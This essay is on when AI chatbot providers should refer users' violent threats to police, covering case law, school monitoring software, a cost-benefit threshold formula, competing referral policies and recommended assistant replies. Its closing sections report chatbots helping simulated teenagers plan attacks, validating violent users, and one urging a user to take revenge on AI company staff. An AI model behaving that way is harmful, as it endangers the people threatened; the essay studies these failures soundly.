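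She has a better argument about her state of mind. In 2023 the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Billy Counterman, who had sent a musician unwanted and increasingly disturbing messages for two years. The Court held that the Constitution requires the state to show that a speaker "consciously disregarded a substantial risk" that others would see the words as threatening violence, according to MTSU's *Counterman v. Colorado (2023)*. Counterman had written to the musician herself, so the Court had no reason to consider a speaker who thinks no one is reading. Wilkins describes the Florida woman as apparently unaware that Anthropic's employees could read her chats. If that is true, it is hard to see how she consciously disregarded that risk.

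Florida courts may require more than the Supreme Court does. In *T.R.W. v. State*, a Florida court required proof that the writer meant to threaten or knew that others would take the message as a threat, while another court declined to choose a standard. The Florida Department of Law Enforcement tells officers in *Florida Case Law Update 24-01* (2023) that they can infer intent from the surrounding evidence, and gives the example of a student whose notebook and web searches about school shootings helped prove the case against him. A prosecutor could use the rest of someone's chat history in the same way. News coverage of cases like this one also makes it harder for the next user to argue in their defence that nobody could have known about the reviewers.

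California law more clearly separates reporting a threat from the crime of making one. In *People v. Felix* (Gilbert, 2001), an appeal court considered a patient who had made threatening statements about his ex-girlfriend in therapy. The therapist had a duty to warn her, but the patient had not committed the crime of making a threat, because that crime requires the speaker to intend the words to reach the victim. In 2021 the California Court of Appeal noted that nothing in *Felix* showed the patient knew his therapist would have to pass the threats on. Under the intent requirement, a confidant's warning doesn't by itself make the original statement a crime. Florida's statute has no such requirement, so a Florida court would need a different reason to reach the same result.

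Authorities can also act on private writing without prosecuting the writer. RCFP's *Student speech protections diminish in 5th Circuit* describes a case in which police arrested a high school student over a diary that laid out plans for attacks like the one at Columbine. Nobody filed criminal charges, but a federal appeals court let the school discipline him.

### What school monitoring shows

American schools have run something like automated escalation for years. Thousands of districts use software such as Gaggle or Lightspeed Alert to scan what students write on school accounts, and staff or police respond to the alerts. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, reports figures that the companies do not publish. Gaggle alerted the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost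 two-thirds to be non-issues, including more than 200 false alarms from homework.

Gaggle also looks for bullying, self-harm and nudity, and an alert counted as real if staff found any problem at all, so the share of alerts that concerned someone about to attack must have been far lower than one in three. In another district, nearly 2,200 students, about a tenth of those enrolled, set off an alert within a year, according to the Associated Press and Seattle Times story *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. At an arts school there, one in four students did, and the school called in one student over a mildly violent scene in a short story. A counsellor defended even the false alarms as a chance to meet students she might not otherwise have met.

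That defence is reasonable when the false alarm ends in a conversation, but in Tennessee in 2023 one put a 13-year-old girl in a cell. Her friends had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she wrote an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle flagged it, and police arrested her the same morning. Her parents' lawsuit says that officers interrogated and strip-searched her and kept her parents from speaking to her until the next day. A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Jeff Patterson, Gaggle's chief executive, said that the school had misused the product and that he wished it had treated the joke as a "teachable moment". But Tennessee law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to police immediately, which left the school little room to do that.

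Some alerts also led to children being taken to hospital for involuntary examination. In Polk County, Florida, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, which led to 72 of these examinations under the Baker Act, about one for every seven alerts. Some of those children may have been in real danger, but Lurye doesn't say how many. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told her that many children remember the experience as traumatic rather than helpful.

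School officials in Lawrence say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Even a handful of prevented deaths would weigh heavily against a thousand wasted alerts, but nobody knows what those students would have done without intervention. Schools are better placed to respond than a chatbot provider because they know the student, can call the parents, and can look at the homework assignment before contacting anyone else. A provider that reports a flagged chat straight to the police skips these checks, which are the easiest ways to discover a mistake.

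### What people stop saying

The harms described so far fall on people who are reported. A larger group may stop talking about violence to a therapist or an AI assistant because they have heard about those reports. Justice Clark predicted in his Tarasoff dissent that this silence would lead to more killings, and the economist Griffin Edwards later tested the prediction.

States adopted their duty-to-warn laws at different times. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), Edwards compared changes in homicide rates in states that had imposed a mandatory duty with changes in states that had not. After accounting for lasting differences between states and for nationwide trends, he estimated that a mandatory duty raised homicides by about 5 per cent. This may be because patients avoid treatment or hide violent thoughts, or because therapists avoid patients who seem dangerous.

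The estimate deserves some suspicion. States did not adopt these laws at random. Many adopted them in the 1980s and early 1990s, when the crack epidemic was raising homicide rates at different times in different places. If a state passed its law just before its crime wave, the law would appear to have caused the increase. Scholars also disagree about which states had a mandatory duty. And the effect is very large for its supposed cause. Americans committed roughly 20,000 homicides a year around 1990, so a 5 per cent rise in the states with a duty would mean several hundred extra deaths a year, all caused by people whom better or franker therapy would have stopped. Edwards had no data on what happened in therapy.

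Even a correct estimate would apply only partly to chatbots. Therapy can make a patient less dangerous, so driving patients away does harm. We don't know whether talking to a chatbot makes a violent person less dangerous, and it seems to make some users more dangerous. Fear of being reported would do good if it stopped a would-be attacker from asking an assistant for help with a plan, but it would do harm if it drove away users who might have calmed down or accepted a suggestion to seek help.

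Evidence about patients' candour is more direct, though it mostly concerns suicide. In *"It is never okay to talk about suicide"*, Blanchard and Farber (2020) asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist. Seventy per cent feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all involuntary hospitalisation. Nearly half said they would be more honest if such consequences were less likely, or if they understood and had some control over what would trigger them. The sample is small and includes only people who had hidden such thoughts, so it can't show how common concealment is. But the fear should be at least as strong in someone who could be reported to the police for what they disclose. The study also suggests that a provider could reduce the harm by publishing a specific rule for referrals.

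Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) tracked traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism before and after June 2013, when the press revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Views fell by roughly 20 to 30 per cent, depending on the calculation, and the longer trend turned downwards too. Interest in terrorism may have been fading anyway, and page views don't show who stayed away. Still, people have more to fear from a chat tied to their name and payment card than from reading an encyclopaedia, which is lawful and nearly anonymous. But an assistant has so many uses that people may keep using it and avoid only certain subjects.

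A provider should want to hear about some of those subjects, such as a mother's intrusive thoughts or a sister's fear that her brother means what he said. Justice Elena Kagan gave a similar reason for the ruling in Counterman's case, writing that a speaker afraid of prosecution may "swallow words that are in fact not true threats". Justice Amy Coney Barrett replied in dissent that true threats "carry little value and impose great costs". Her point applies well to messages sent to a victim, but a threat confided to an assistant has some value because it may be the only warning anyone gets.

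### The burden on police

OpenAI currently makes about 800 referrals a year, which would add little to police work if they were spread across the roughly 18,000 police agencies in the United States. The number would rise if the law required providers to report every flag. In the earlier invented example, a classifier flags a million harmless users a year. If each check took an officer four hours, the checks would occupy about 2,000 full-time officers, nearly all of them investigating people who would never have attacked anyone.

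Weak reports also draw attention away from strong ones. On 5 January 2018 a caller told the FBI's tip line that Nikolas Cruz had guns and might attack a school. The FBI did not pass the tip to its Miami office, and on 14 February Cruz killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. The FBI admitted that its staff had not followed procedure. The tip was specific and staff misjudged it, so volume alone does not explain the failure. But staff who spend their days closing empty tips will make that mistake more easily. Hanson similarly warns in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* that too many false reports under the new state laws on self-harm could overwhelm the systems that receive them.

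A provider bears little of the harm from a false alarm. It can protect its reputation by sending a doubtful case to police, who then have to spend time on it and answer for the outcome. This makes over-reporting tempting after a publicised miss.

### What a miss costs

The attacker at Tumbler Ridge killed eight people besides herself. The best argument for accepting many false alarms to avoid one miss is that no number of embarrassing police visits is obviously worse than those deaths. A miss also harms wounded survivors, children who hid in classrooms, and families who later learn that a company had read the warning.

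Mass shootings dominate the debate because they make news, but far more killers attack a partner, a relative or an acquaintance. In those cases, police who already have a confession and a weapon may see no reason to read the killer's chats, so missed threats could be common without anyone noticing. People are even less likely to check the chats after non-fatal violence.

A miss means nobody intervenes during the period when intervention is easiest, often before the person has committed any crime. In the German school cases, that period typically lasted about a year. After an attack, little can be done except hold a trial, and the attacker is often dead. A miss also harms the attacker, since a teenager stopped at 17 may still have an ordinary adult life.

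If the provider says nothing about a real threat, the intended victim loses the chance to protect herself. A woman who learns that her former husband has told a chatbot he will kill her can stay with a friend, change the locks or ask a court for a protective order. She may also know things about him that no reviewer or police officer knows. Much of the complaint by Tatiana Tarasoff's parents was that she never got that chance. The woman would probably want to be told, even though a mistaken warning could leave her frightened for years and a correct one could provoke him if he finds out.

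An attack by a user is a miss only if the provider had information it could have acted on. After the Florida State University shooting of April 2025, OpenAI told a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Whether OpenAI is right depends on what was in the gunman's chats.

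### How many attacks referrals have prevented

Nobody knows how many attacks referrals have prevented. The number depends on two probabilities that people tend to merge: whether the user would have attacked, and whether a report would have stopped the attack. Suppose that a tenth of referred users would otherwise attack, and that police would stop one in five of those. Out of 50 referrals, police would stop one attacker, miss four, and visit 45 people who were never going to attack. If police stopped four in five instead, the same 50 referrals would prevent four attacks, with the same 45 false alarms. That improvement depends on what police and health services do with a report, so a better classifier could not produce it.

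Earlier contact with police did not stop Van Rootselaar or Saari, so the second probability is well below one. In some cases, a police visit could make things worse by humiliating someone who already feels that violence is the last option.

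## Choosing the threshold for each response

A threshold is the estimated probability of violence above which a provider makes a given response. It depends on how much harm a false alarm would cause and how much harm the response could prevent, so each response level needs its own threshold. For example, a provider can justify asking a question on evidence far too weak to justify calling the police.

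### Deriving the threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a user will attack someone, *C* the loss from a false alarm, and *L* the loss from an attack. Let *r* be the share of *L* that the response would prevent. A referral that stops one attack in five has an *r* of 0.2.

If the provider does nothing, the expected loss is *pL*. If it responds, there is a probability of 1 − *p* that the user was harmless, in which case the response costs *C* and achieves nothing. There is a probability of *p* that the user was going to attack, in which case the response still leaves (1 − *r*)*L* of the loss. Responding is better than doing nothing when

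$$(1-p)C + p(1-r)L < pL$$

Taking *p*(1 − *r*)*L* from both sides leaves (1 − *p*)*C* < *prL*, and solving for *p* gives the rule:

$$p > \frac{C}{C + rL}$$

If *rL* is 99 times *C*, the threshold is 1 per cent. Among users exactly at that threshold, the provider would report 99 harmless people for every attacker. Anyone who finds this unacceptable must think either that a mistaken report does more than one ninety-ninth of the harm a correct one prevents, or that weighing harms against benefits is the wrong way to decide. Across all referrals, the provider would report fewer than 99 harmless people for every attacker, because many cases would be well above the threshold.

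The table applies the rule to four responses, using invented numbers. One unit of harm is the annoyance of a needless safety question, and an attack is 10 million units.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Share of loss averted | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety question in the chat | 1 | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Account ban | 500 | 1% | about 1 in 200 |
| Referral to police | 20,000 | 20% | about 1 in 100 |
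| Warning to the target | 100,000 | 40% | about 1 in 40 |

In the earlier example of an assistant with a billion users, one user in a million was an attacker, compared with about one in 1,100 of the users the classifier flagged. With the values in this table, the assistant should ask everyone the classifier flags whether they mean to hurt someone, but it should not ask every user. The provider should not send those flags straight to police. Among users still flagged after human review, about one in 15 was an attacker, which is enough for a referral.

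Even then, a referral may not be the best choice, because the formula compares each response only with doing nothing. An hour's investigation might clear most of the harmless people with little burden, and a question in the chat might clear some within a minute. Waiting is a mistake only if the attack could come in the meantime or the provider might lose contact with the user. This is a good reason to consider whether a threat is imminent, since a threat to attack next year may be just as sincere as a threat to attack tonight but leaves time to try less burdensome steps first.

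The threshold for a ban is surprisingly high. A ban hurts a harmless user only a fortieth as much as a referral does, but its threshold is half as high because it prevents so little harm. If banned users moved to another chatbot, *r* would be zero and the threshold would be 100 per cent. The provider might still ban them for refusing to follow its rules, but it could not claim that the ban protected anyone.

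OpenAI already sets lower thresholds for milder responses. In October 2026, it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end chats in which someone appears to be fixating on violence, and that it might temporarily pause an account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). Neither step requires an imminent threat. ChatGPT will also become more cautious with information that someone could misuse when a user's recent chats show "warning signs", though Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not define the term. Even ending a chat, which seems to do little harm, prevents the assistant from finding out what the user meant.

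### Liberty, trust and other costs without a price

Nobody can look up the value of *C* for a police visit. A reader who thinks a needless visit is ten times worse than the table assumes should set the referral threshold at 9 per cent, and one who thinks it is a hundred times worse should set it at 50 per cent. These readers could disagree about almost every case even if they shared the same facts about police, users and violence.

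The threshold depends just as much on the loss from an attack. If an attack would kill eight people instead of one, and the provider counts the loss as eight times greater, the referral threshold falls from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 800. Someone who assumes a large enough death toll can use the formula to justify sending police to almost anyone.

The formula also adds together harms to different people, since a false alarm harms the user while the protection goes to somebody else. This assumes that it is fair to frighten 99 harmless people in order to report one attacker. Many people would say that someone who has only written angry words has a right to be left alone, whatever the total. They would treat liberty as a limit on what the provider may do, and no value of *C* properly expresses such a limit.

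Trust is also difficult to account for, because a provider can't estimate the damage to it case by case. A single referral that nobody hears about does little harm, but a known practice of making referrals changes what millions of people are willing to type. If dangerous users also stop confiding, the provider will see fewer real threats, and the policy will prevent less violence than the formula predicts.

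A provider that had settled all this would still need to know *p*, and no provider has shown that its staff can estimate it. Policies therefore use facts that a reviewer can look for instead, such as a target, a weapon or a date. The competing rules for police referral differ on which of these facts a reviewer must find and who decides when some are missing.

### Imminent threats to an identifiable target

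Cheon and colleagues start from the principle that a provider should use a conversation only to reply to it. They accept monitoring for abuse if the provider discloses it, but hold that anyone who wants to send a conversation to the state has to justify it. They acknowledge that this is a moral choice, not a norm they observed among users.

Under their proposal, a provider may refer a user only if a human has judged, from facts in the conversation, that someone's life or physical safety is at serious risk. Normally, the harm must also be imminent, and it must be clear which person, place or group is in danger. The researchers derived these conditions by comparing the American health privacy rules known as HIPAA, the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act, and California's rules for psychotherapists. All three allow disclosure only for serious harm and require some form of urgency,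 but only the California rules require an identifiable victim.

Cheon and colleagues allow one narrow exception. If a user has made concrete preparations, such as getting a weapon or scouting a location, the provider may refer them without knowing the target or the date. A human must first confirm that the user intends to attack and has a realistic chance of doing so. The provider must also publish the exception in advance, including the kinds of facts that decide a referral. Users who meet neither test would get warnings, account restrictions or information about where to find counselling.

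This rule gives users fair notice and keeps reviewers from speculating about someone's character. Police also get the reports they can most easily act on, since they know whom to protect and roughly when. They will not be sent to the home of someone who writes horrible things but prepares nothing.

Its main weakness is that intentions can last for months without becoming imminent. The German school attackers first leaked their intentions at least 70 days before they acted. The exception helps only if users mention their preparations, and a teenager whose father keeps guns may not need to make any. If the provider publishes the facts it bases its decisions on, a careful attacker can also learn what to leave out, even if the detection methods stay secret.

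This rule would probably have prevented a referral in Van Rootselaar's case, unless her June 2025 chats contained preparations that have not become public. Cheon and colleagues could reply that any rule loose enough to catch her would also catch many harmless people who wrote similar things. That may be true, but the argument depends on how many such people there are, and nobody has published a count.

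### A duty to have a policy and follow it

New York University's Center on Tech Policy has proposed regulating both how providers decide and when they should report. Its framework would reserve referrals for credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence, and would require human review of each referral. Providers would have discretion over content that is concerning but not clearly illegal, and cases linked to a personal crisis might go to the 988 crisis line. According to the Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911*, the framework's central requirement is that providers maintain, disclose and follow a policy for escalating threats of violence. They would have no general duty to monitor, and would be held accountable for carrying out the policy in good faith.

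This approach spares legislators from guessing the right threshold while the evidence is so poor. Providers could try different rules, and outsiders could compare the results. A published policy would also make it harder for an executive to overrule the investigators for public relations reasons, as the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege happened. If the policy left each decision to trained investigators, a regulator could check who had made it.

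But a provider could publish a weak policy and follow it in good faith. The fixed part of the framework also sets a threshold at least as high as the one OpenAI applied in June 2025, which did not require a threat to be specific. Van Rootselaar's account would probably have fallen within the provider's discretion, which OpenAI used to ban her and tell nobody. If discretion covers measures such as bans but not referrals, the framework's threshold is higher than the one Cheon and colleagues propose, because it has no exception for someone who has bought a weapon but not chosen a target.

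### OpenAI's revised criteria

OpenAI's August 2025 policy allowed referrals to police but did not promise them. By April 2026, OpenAI had committed to notifying police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It added that its criteria are flexible, because a user may never explicitly discuss the target, means and timing of planned violence.

The written standard still requires the risk to be imminent and credible, but reviewers may now infer the danger from the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

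Researchers know that some attackers choose a target late, so a reviewer who waits for a target, a weapon and a date may be waiting for decisions the user has not yet made.

Cheon and colleagues object that the change may lead providers to report people for what they might do, not for plans their conversations reveal. Little seems to prevent this, because if a user can be an imminent danger without stating a target, means or timing, the decision depends heavily on the reviewer's impression. OpenAI grades the risk in serious cases using "structured criteria" but has not published them, so users can't tell what would get them reported, and outsiders can't tell whether staff apply the criteria consistently. OpenAI could answer much of this objection by publishing the criteria, without making them stricter.

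Sixteen days after the Tumbler Ridge attack, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in outside experts "several months ago" to refine its criteria, which suggests the revision began before the attack. If OpenAI had already adopted the looser criteria by February 2026, it had not used them to reconsider the account it banned in June 2025. A provider that lowers its threshold should review recent cases that fell just short of the old one. There should be few of them, and reviewers have already read them once.

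### The lower bar that victims' families want

The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs are suing over one decision and have not drafted a general rule, but the allegations Bond describes suggest one. Under that rule, a provider would have to tell the police if its own investigators found a threat credible and recommended reporting it, even without proof that the attack was imminent. Executives could not overrule the recommendation.

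Families have good reason to distrust a threshold that the provider chose for itself. The provider doesn't bear the loss when a user kills someone, and it won't pay damages if courts find that it had no duty to report, so it has an incentive to set the threshold too high. Liability would force it to take those deaths into account. Lior adds that a duty to protect or warn could make it somewhat clearer to AI companies what courts will expect of them.

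However, the families know which account belonged to the killer. The reviewers did not know this in June 2025, so a fair rule would have to cover every account that looked the same to them. A provider that is liable for misses but not for false alarms also has an incentive to report almost everyone. Courts or legislators could reduce that incentive by making the provider liable for careless reports as well.

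A provider could also avoid this duty, like Lior's, by discouraging investigators from writing down that a threat is credible. Basing the duty on what the investigators saw would prevent that, but a court would then have to decide, with hindsight, what they should have concluded.

### Disclosure only on legal demand

Some civil-liberties advocates would let providers disclose chats only when the law compels it, for example through a warrant. Others want an "AI privilege" that would protect chats as the law protects conversations with a lawyer or doctor. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, called for one in 2025.

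Police seeking a warrant already suspect someone when they ask for records, whereas a provider making a referral produces the suspicion itself by searching private conversations, as Cheon and colleagues observe. Many of the people whose conversations it searches have no one else to confide in. Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* notes that nearly half of Americans with a known mental health condition never seek help, and that fear of intervention without consent deters some people from calling 988, although the line uses police only as a last resort. The article is about suicide, but fear of the police could also stop people from talking about violent thoughts.

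Police can't demand a chat they don't know about. If only the provider has seen the threat, a rule of waiting for a legal demand means in practice that police get the chat after the attack. The comparison with lawyers and doctors doesn't support such a strict rule either. Under *Tarasoff* and *Smith v. Jones*, confidentiality can be broken when a life is in danger, so a privilege modelled on that of lawyers and doctors would allow referrals.

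Confidentiality is also harder to defend for chatbots than for therapists, because many chatbots will help a user plan violence. In March 2026 CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate published tests in which researchers asked ten chatbots for help plotting a violent attack. The chatbots assisted in 80 per cent of the 720 responses, giving details such as campus maps and advice on weapons, according to The New Republic's *AI Chatbots Are Unleashing Violence Among Kids*. The results varied widely between products, and Claude and Snapchat's My AI typically refused.

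Advocates of confidentiality have a stronger case when they object to punishing people for what they confide. Cheon and colleagues suggest keeping referrals but requiring prosecutors to get separate approval from a judge before using a referred conversation to punish the user for the conversation itself. The proposal is modeled on a federal rule that bars using drug and alcohol treatment records against a patient unless the patient consents or a court orders it. Police could still visit the user, and they could use the chat as evidence of another crime under ordinary procedures.

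This protection would lower *C* in the formula. If it reduced the harm of a mistaken referral from 20,000 units to 5,000, the threshold would fall from 1 per cent to 0.25 per cent. A legislature that wants providers to report more threats could therefore begin by making mistaken reports less harmful.

### Six disclosures

The following disclosures are invented. In each case, a human has read the whole conversation and found no sign that the user is joking or testing the assistant.

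- The boss: "He tore into me in front of everyone again. I swear I'm going to kill him."
- The school: over four evenings, a user describes himself shooting people in a school corridor. He never calls it a story, and he mentions no particular school, weapon of his own or date.
- The ex-wife: "Dana took my kids. One day I'll kill her for it." The user has written much the same every week for two months.
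- The rifle: "Picked it up today, plus 300 rounds. It's not for hunting. Haven't decided where yet, but people are going to remember me."
- The daughter: "I'm ending it on Sunday and I'm taking my little girl with me. I can't leave her with them."
- The gym: "I bought the gun. Mark Ellis leaves the gym at seven on Friday and he isn't getting home."

The table shows whether the provider would refer each user to police under each rule. The entries for OpenAI are estimates because its detailed criteria are secret. The entries for the families assume that investigators find every threat credible except the one against the boss.

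| Disclosure | Cheon and colleagues | NYU framework | OpenAI's revised criteria | Families' lower bar | Legal demand only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boss | No | No | No | No | No |
| The school | No | Provider's discretion | Probably | Yes | No |
| The ex-wife | No | Provider's discretion | Unclear | Yes | No |
| The rifle | Allowed by the exception | Provider's discretion | Probably | Yes | No |
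| The daughter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The gym | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Nobody would report the man who is furious with his boss. At a threshold of 1 per cent, a referral would make sense only if at least one in a hundred people who write what he wrote went on to attack, which is implausible given how often people say this sort of thing. The assistant can still ask whether he means it, because the rules apply only to referrals.

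The threat against Mark Ellis is an equally clear case for disclosure. It has a named target, a weapon, a place and a time, and police could both visit the user and warn Ellis. If the company disclosed chats only on legal demand, Ellis would go to the gym on Friday without a warning.

The father's message is also urgent, though a reviewer could easily file it under suicide and overlook the threat to the child. In a similar case, Cheon and colleagues would tell police about the danger to the family, sharing only the part of the conversation about the risk to others, and direct the user to crisis support for the danger to himself. Relying on 988 alone would be risky. MindSite News' *Chicago Research Team Working to Help 988 and 911 Work Better Together* reports that 988 staff are reluctant to transfer calls to 911, the American emergency number, because they fear that an armed response could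 end in injury or arrest. That fear is understandable, but this child might need the police.

Cheon and colleagues wrote their exception for cases like the rifle. Their own examples include a similar message from a user who has bought a gun to carry out an attack but has set no date or place. Many people lawfully buy a rifle and ammunition, so the purchase matters less than what the user says about its purpose in the last two sentences. Given those sentences, the chance of an attack is probably well above 1 per cent, even allowing for empty boasts, and he seems to have strangers in mind. The NYU framework would leave this case to the provider's discretion, which is a serious flaw.

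The school case resembles what the public knows of Van Rootselaar's June 2025 chats, and O'Leary's concession about that account suggests that OpenAI would now refer it. Whether that is the right decision depends on what share of people who write such scenes, night after night and in the first person, later attack someone. Nobody has published that share. If it is one in 10,000, police would visit 9,999 harmless people for each attacker. If it is one in 50, OpenAI should have made the referral in June 2025, even judging only by what it knew then. Providers hold the conversations needed to start estimating the share, but they would also have to learn what became of the users. Until someone has done that, a provider has reason to investigate such an account more thoroughly before deciding, and to avoid a ban that would stop it from seeing the user's later chats.

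Imminence rules handle the ex-wife case worst. "One day" is not imminent, and the user has mentioned no weapon, so Cheon and colleagues would not allow a referral. Yet he has a real target, a motive and a history with her, he has repeated the threat for two months, and threats between people who have been close predict violence better than threats against strangers. Even without arresting him, police could tell Dana about the threats, and she may know whether he owns a gun or has started driving past her house. Under an imminence rule, the provider would have to wait until he mentioned a date or a weapon, which he might never do.

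## What the assistant should say and do in the conversation

The assistant has to answer Dana's former husband within seconds, whatever the provider decides about him. If it replies well, it may find out whether he owns a gun and persuade him to stay away from Dana tonight. It may also make the danger worse by agreeing that she deserves to be harmed or by helping him find out where she lives now.

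### A reply in six steps

The steps below combine the questions that threat assessors ask with the methods of suicide counsellors, who ask directly about intent and try to limit a person's access to the means of suicide. No published trial seems to have tested the whole sequence on people who threaten others.

When a user threatens to hurt a boss they call a liar, the assistant should first respond to the user's feelings without engaging with the plan. It can say "That sounds humiliating" to acknowledge the anger, but not "he had it coming," which endorses the violence. It also shouldn't agree that the boss is a liar, because it has heard only one side of the quarrel. Moore and colleagues, in their study of delusional chat logs, cite research suggesting that patients can benefit from talking about thoughts of harming others, but they warn that indulging a violent fantasy may make it worse.

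The assistant should ask in plain words whether the user means the threat. If the answer is yes or unclear, it should ask who is in danger, whether the user has a weapon, and where the user and the other person are now. It should ask only one or two questions at a time, because a long list reads like a form. The questions should be about things that already exist, such as a gun or a plan. A question like "Would you wait for him after work?" suggests a method, which a reviewer may later mistake for the user's own idea. Many people will reply that they were only angry, and the conversation can return to what upset them. Some of them will be lying, but asking takes so little effort that it is still worth doing.

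Once a user has made a threat, the assistant should refuse any request that would help carry it out, even one that would be harmless from anyone else. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude gives the example of a user who asks how to whittle a knife. Claude should normally explain, but should refuse if the user says the knife is for killing their sister. Claude may then stay wary for the rest of the conversation, even if the user says it was a joke.

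OpenAI is adding a rule that ChatGPT will not reconstruct past mass attacks or explain how the attackers got their weapons, whether or not it detects a threat and whatever the user's age or reason for asking. People can still ask how an attack affected its victims and how to recognise warning signs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*. Users can't get around the rule by claiming to be novelists, but ChatGPT will also refuse real novelists who ask for these details.

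The fourth step is to ask the user to get some distance from the weapon and the target. The request should be small and immediate, such as giving the gun to a friend, handing over the car keys, or not answering the target's messages tonight. A user can agree to any of these without giving up the grievance.

The assistant should also name someone to contact now. If the user has a gun, a brother they have already mentioned may be better than a hotline, because he can come over and take it. If the user is about to act, the right contact is the emergency number. There are also specialist services, such as Britain's Respect Phoneline, which takes calls from people worried about their own abusive behaviour towards a partner.

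Finally, the assistant should come back to the subject once or twice after the user has moved on. If it keeps memories between chats, it can ask again the next day, when the user has had time to calm down. Most people who type "I'll kill him" will need only the first two steps.

The best evidence that written steps help comes from Areias and colleagues, who work for the digital health company Sword Health. When their system detected a risk, it gave the model a protocol to follow. Psychologists judged whether each reply was clear and proportionate and included questions about the risk, suitable crisis resources and follow-up. The estimated share of proper replies rose from 62.9 to 88.5 per cent for GPT-5-chat, and from 28.3 to 87.5 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B, an open model. The protocol did not make the replies noticeably colder. However, the figures combine self-harm with harm to others, another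 model played the patients, and the starting figure for GPT-5-chat is very uncertain (28 to 86 per cent).

### Good and bad replies to the same user

In this invented conversation, a user has just argued with a colleague. Both columns show replies to the same messages, though in a real conversation a better reply would change what he wrote next.

| The user writes | Poor reply | Better reply |
|---|---|---|
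| Kyle told the whole shift I stole from the till. I'm going to kill him. | You have every right to be furious. People like Kyle need to learn that actions have consequences. | That sounds humiliating, especially in front of everyone. When you say you're going to kill him, do you mean it? |
| Maybe. I've got my dad's shotgun in the truck. | I'm sorry you're feeling this way. Please consider talking to a mental health professional. | I'm glad you told me. Please stay away from Kyle tonight. Could your dad come and take the gun? If you think you might use it, call 911 now. |
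| Dad's at home. What time does the shop shut? | The shop closes at 10 p.m. | I won't help with anything about where Kyle will be. Will you ring your dad now, while we're talking? |
| Forget it. Can you fix my CV? | Of course! Paste it here. | Yes. First, where's the shotgun, and did you reach your dad? |

The first poor reply sides with the user against Kyle. The second sounds caring but ignores the gun, and an appointment next week won't help tonight. The third misses that asking when the shop closes suggests the user is thinking of going back. Refusing to answer that question prevents little by itself, because anyone can look up the closing time. The last reply treats the threat as over because the user changed the subject. A human reviewer should also be looking at the conversation by the second message, however well the assistant is handling it.

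### How models behave

Models often fail at these steps, and which ones fail depends on how researchers test them.

CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested how often chatbots withhold practical help from would-be attackers. In November and December 2025 the researchers posed as 13-year-old boys planning attacks in 18 scenarios. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* lists the ten chatbots tested as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. The New Republic reported that the chatbots gave assistance in 80 per cent of the 720 responses, but that figure may be a little high, since other press reports put it at about 75 per cent.

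Perplexity assisted the user every time and Meta AI did so in 97 per cent of responses, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Claude was the only chatbot that consistently tried to talk the user out of an attack, which it did in 76 per cent of responses. The researchers made the cases fairly easy by planting clues to the user's motives, such as racist remarks and incel slang. Failing them is therefore a serious fault, though passing shows only that a chatbot can recognise an obvious attacker. Developers have since replaced many of the models.

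In the chat logs of people who had come to harm, Moore and colleagues confirmed 82 messages in which a user voiced violent thoughts. The chatbot, usually GPT-4o, validated the user's feelings in about 60 per cent of these cases but discouraged violence in only 17 per cent. When users voiced suicidal thoughts, it discouraged self-harm in 56 per cent of cases. One user wanted to kill people at an AI company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and take revenge afterwards.

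The paper's introduction and chart show chatbots encouraging violence in a third of cases, but its main text gives the figure as 17 per cent. Both rates are far too high, though the lower one may be a mistake, because it matches the rate at which chatbots discouraged violence.

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 589 excerpts from 18 of these users' logs. Each model received a real conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply, which GPT-5.1 scored. The table shows the results on violence for six models. The researchers also tested other GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen models.

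| Model | Replies that discouraged violence | Replies that facilitated violence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 51.0% | 0.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 20.6% | 14.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.9% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B (low reasoning) | 8.2% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o | 7.2% | 9.3% |

These percentages cover every reply in the chosen excerpts, including replies to messages that contained no threat, so even a perfect model would score below 100 per cent on discouraging violence. The excerpts behind each column come from only four users. The evidence that long conversations weaken safeguards is more reliable. GPT-5.4 discouraged violence less often when it had more of the earlier conversation to read. With 350 extra messages, its rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30 to 41 per cent.

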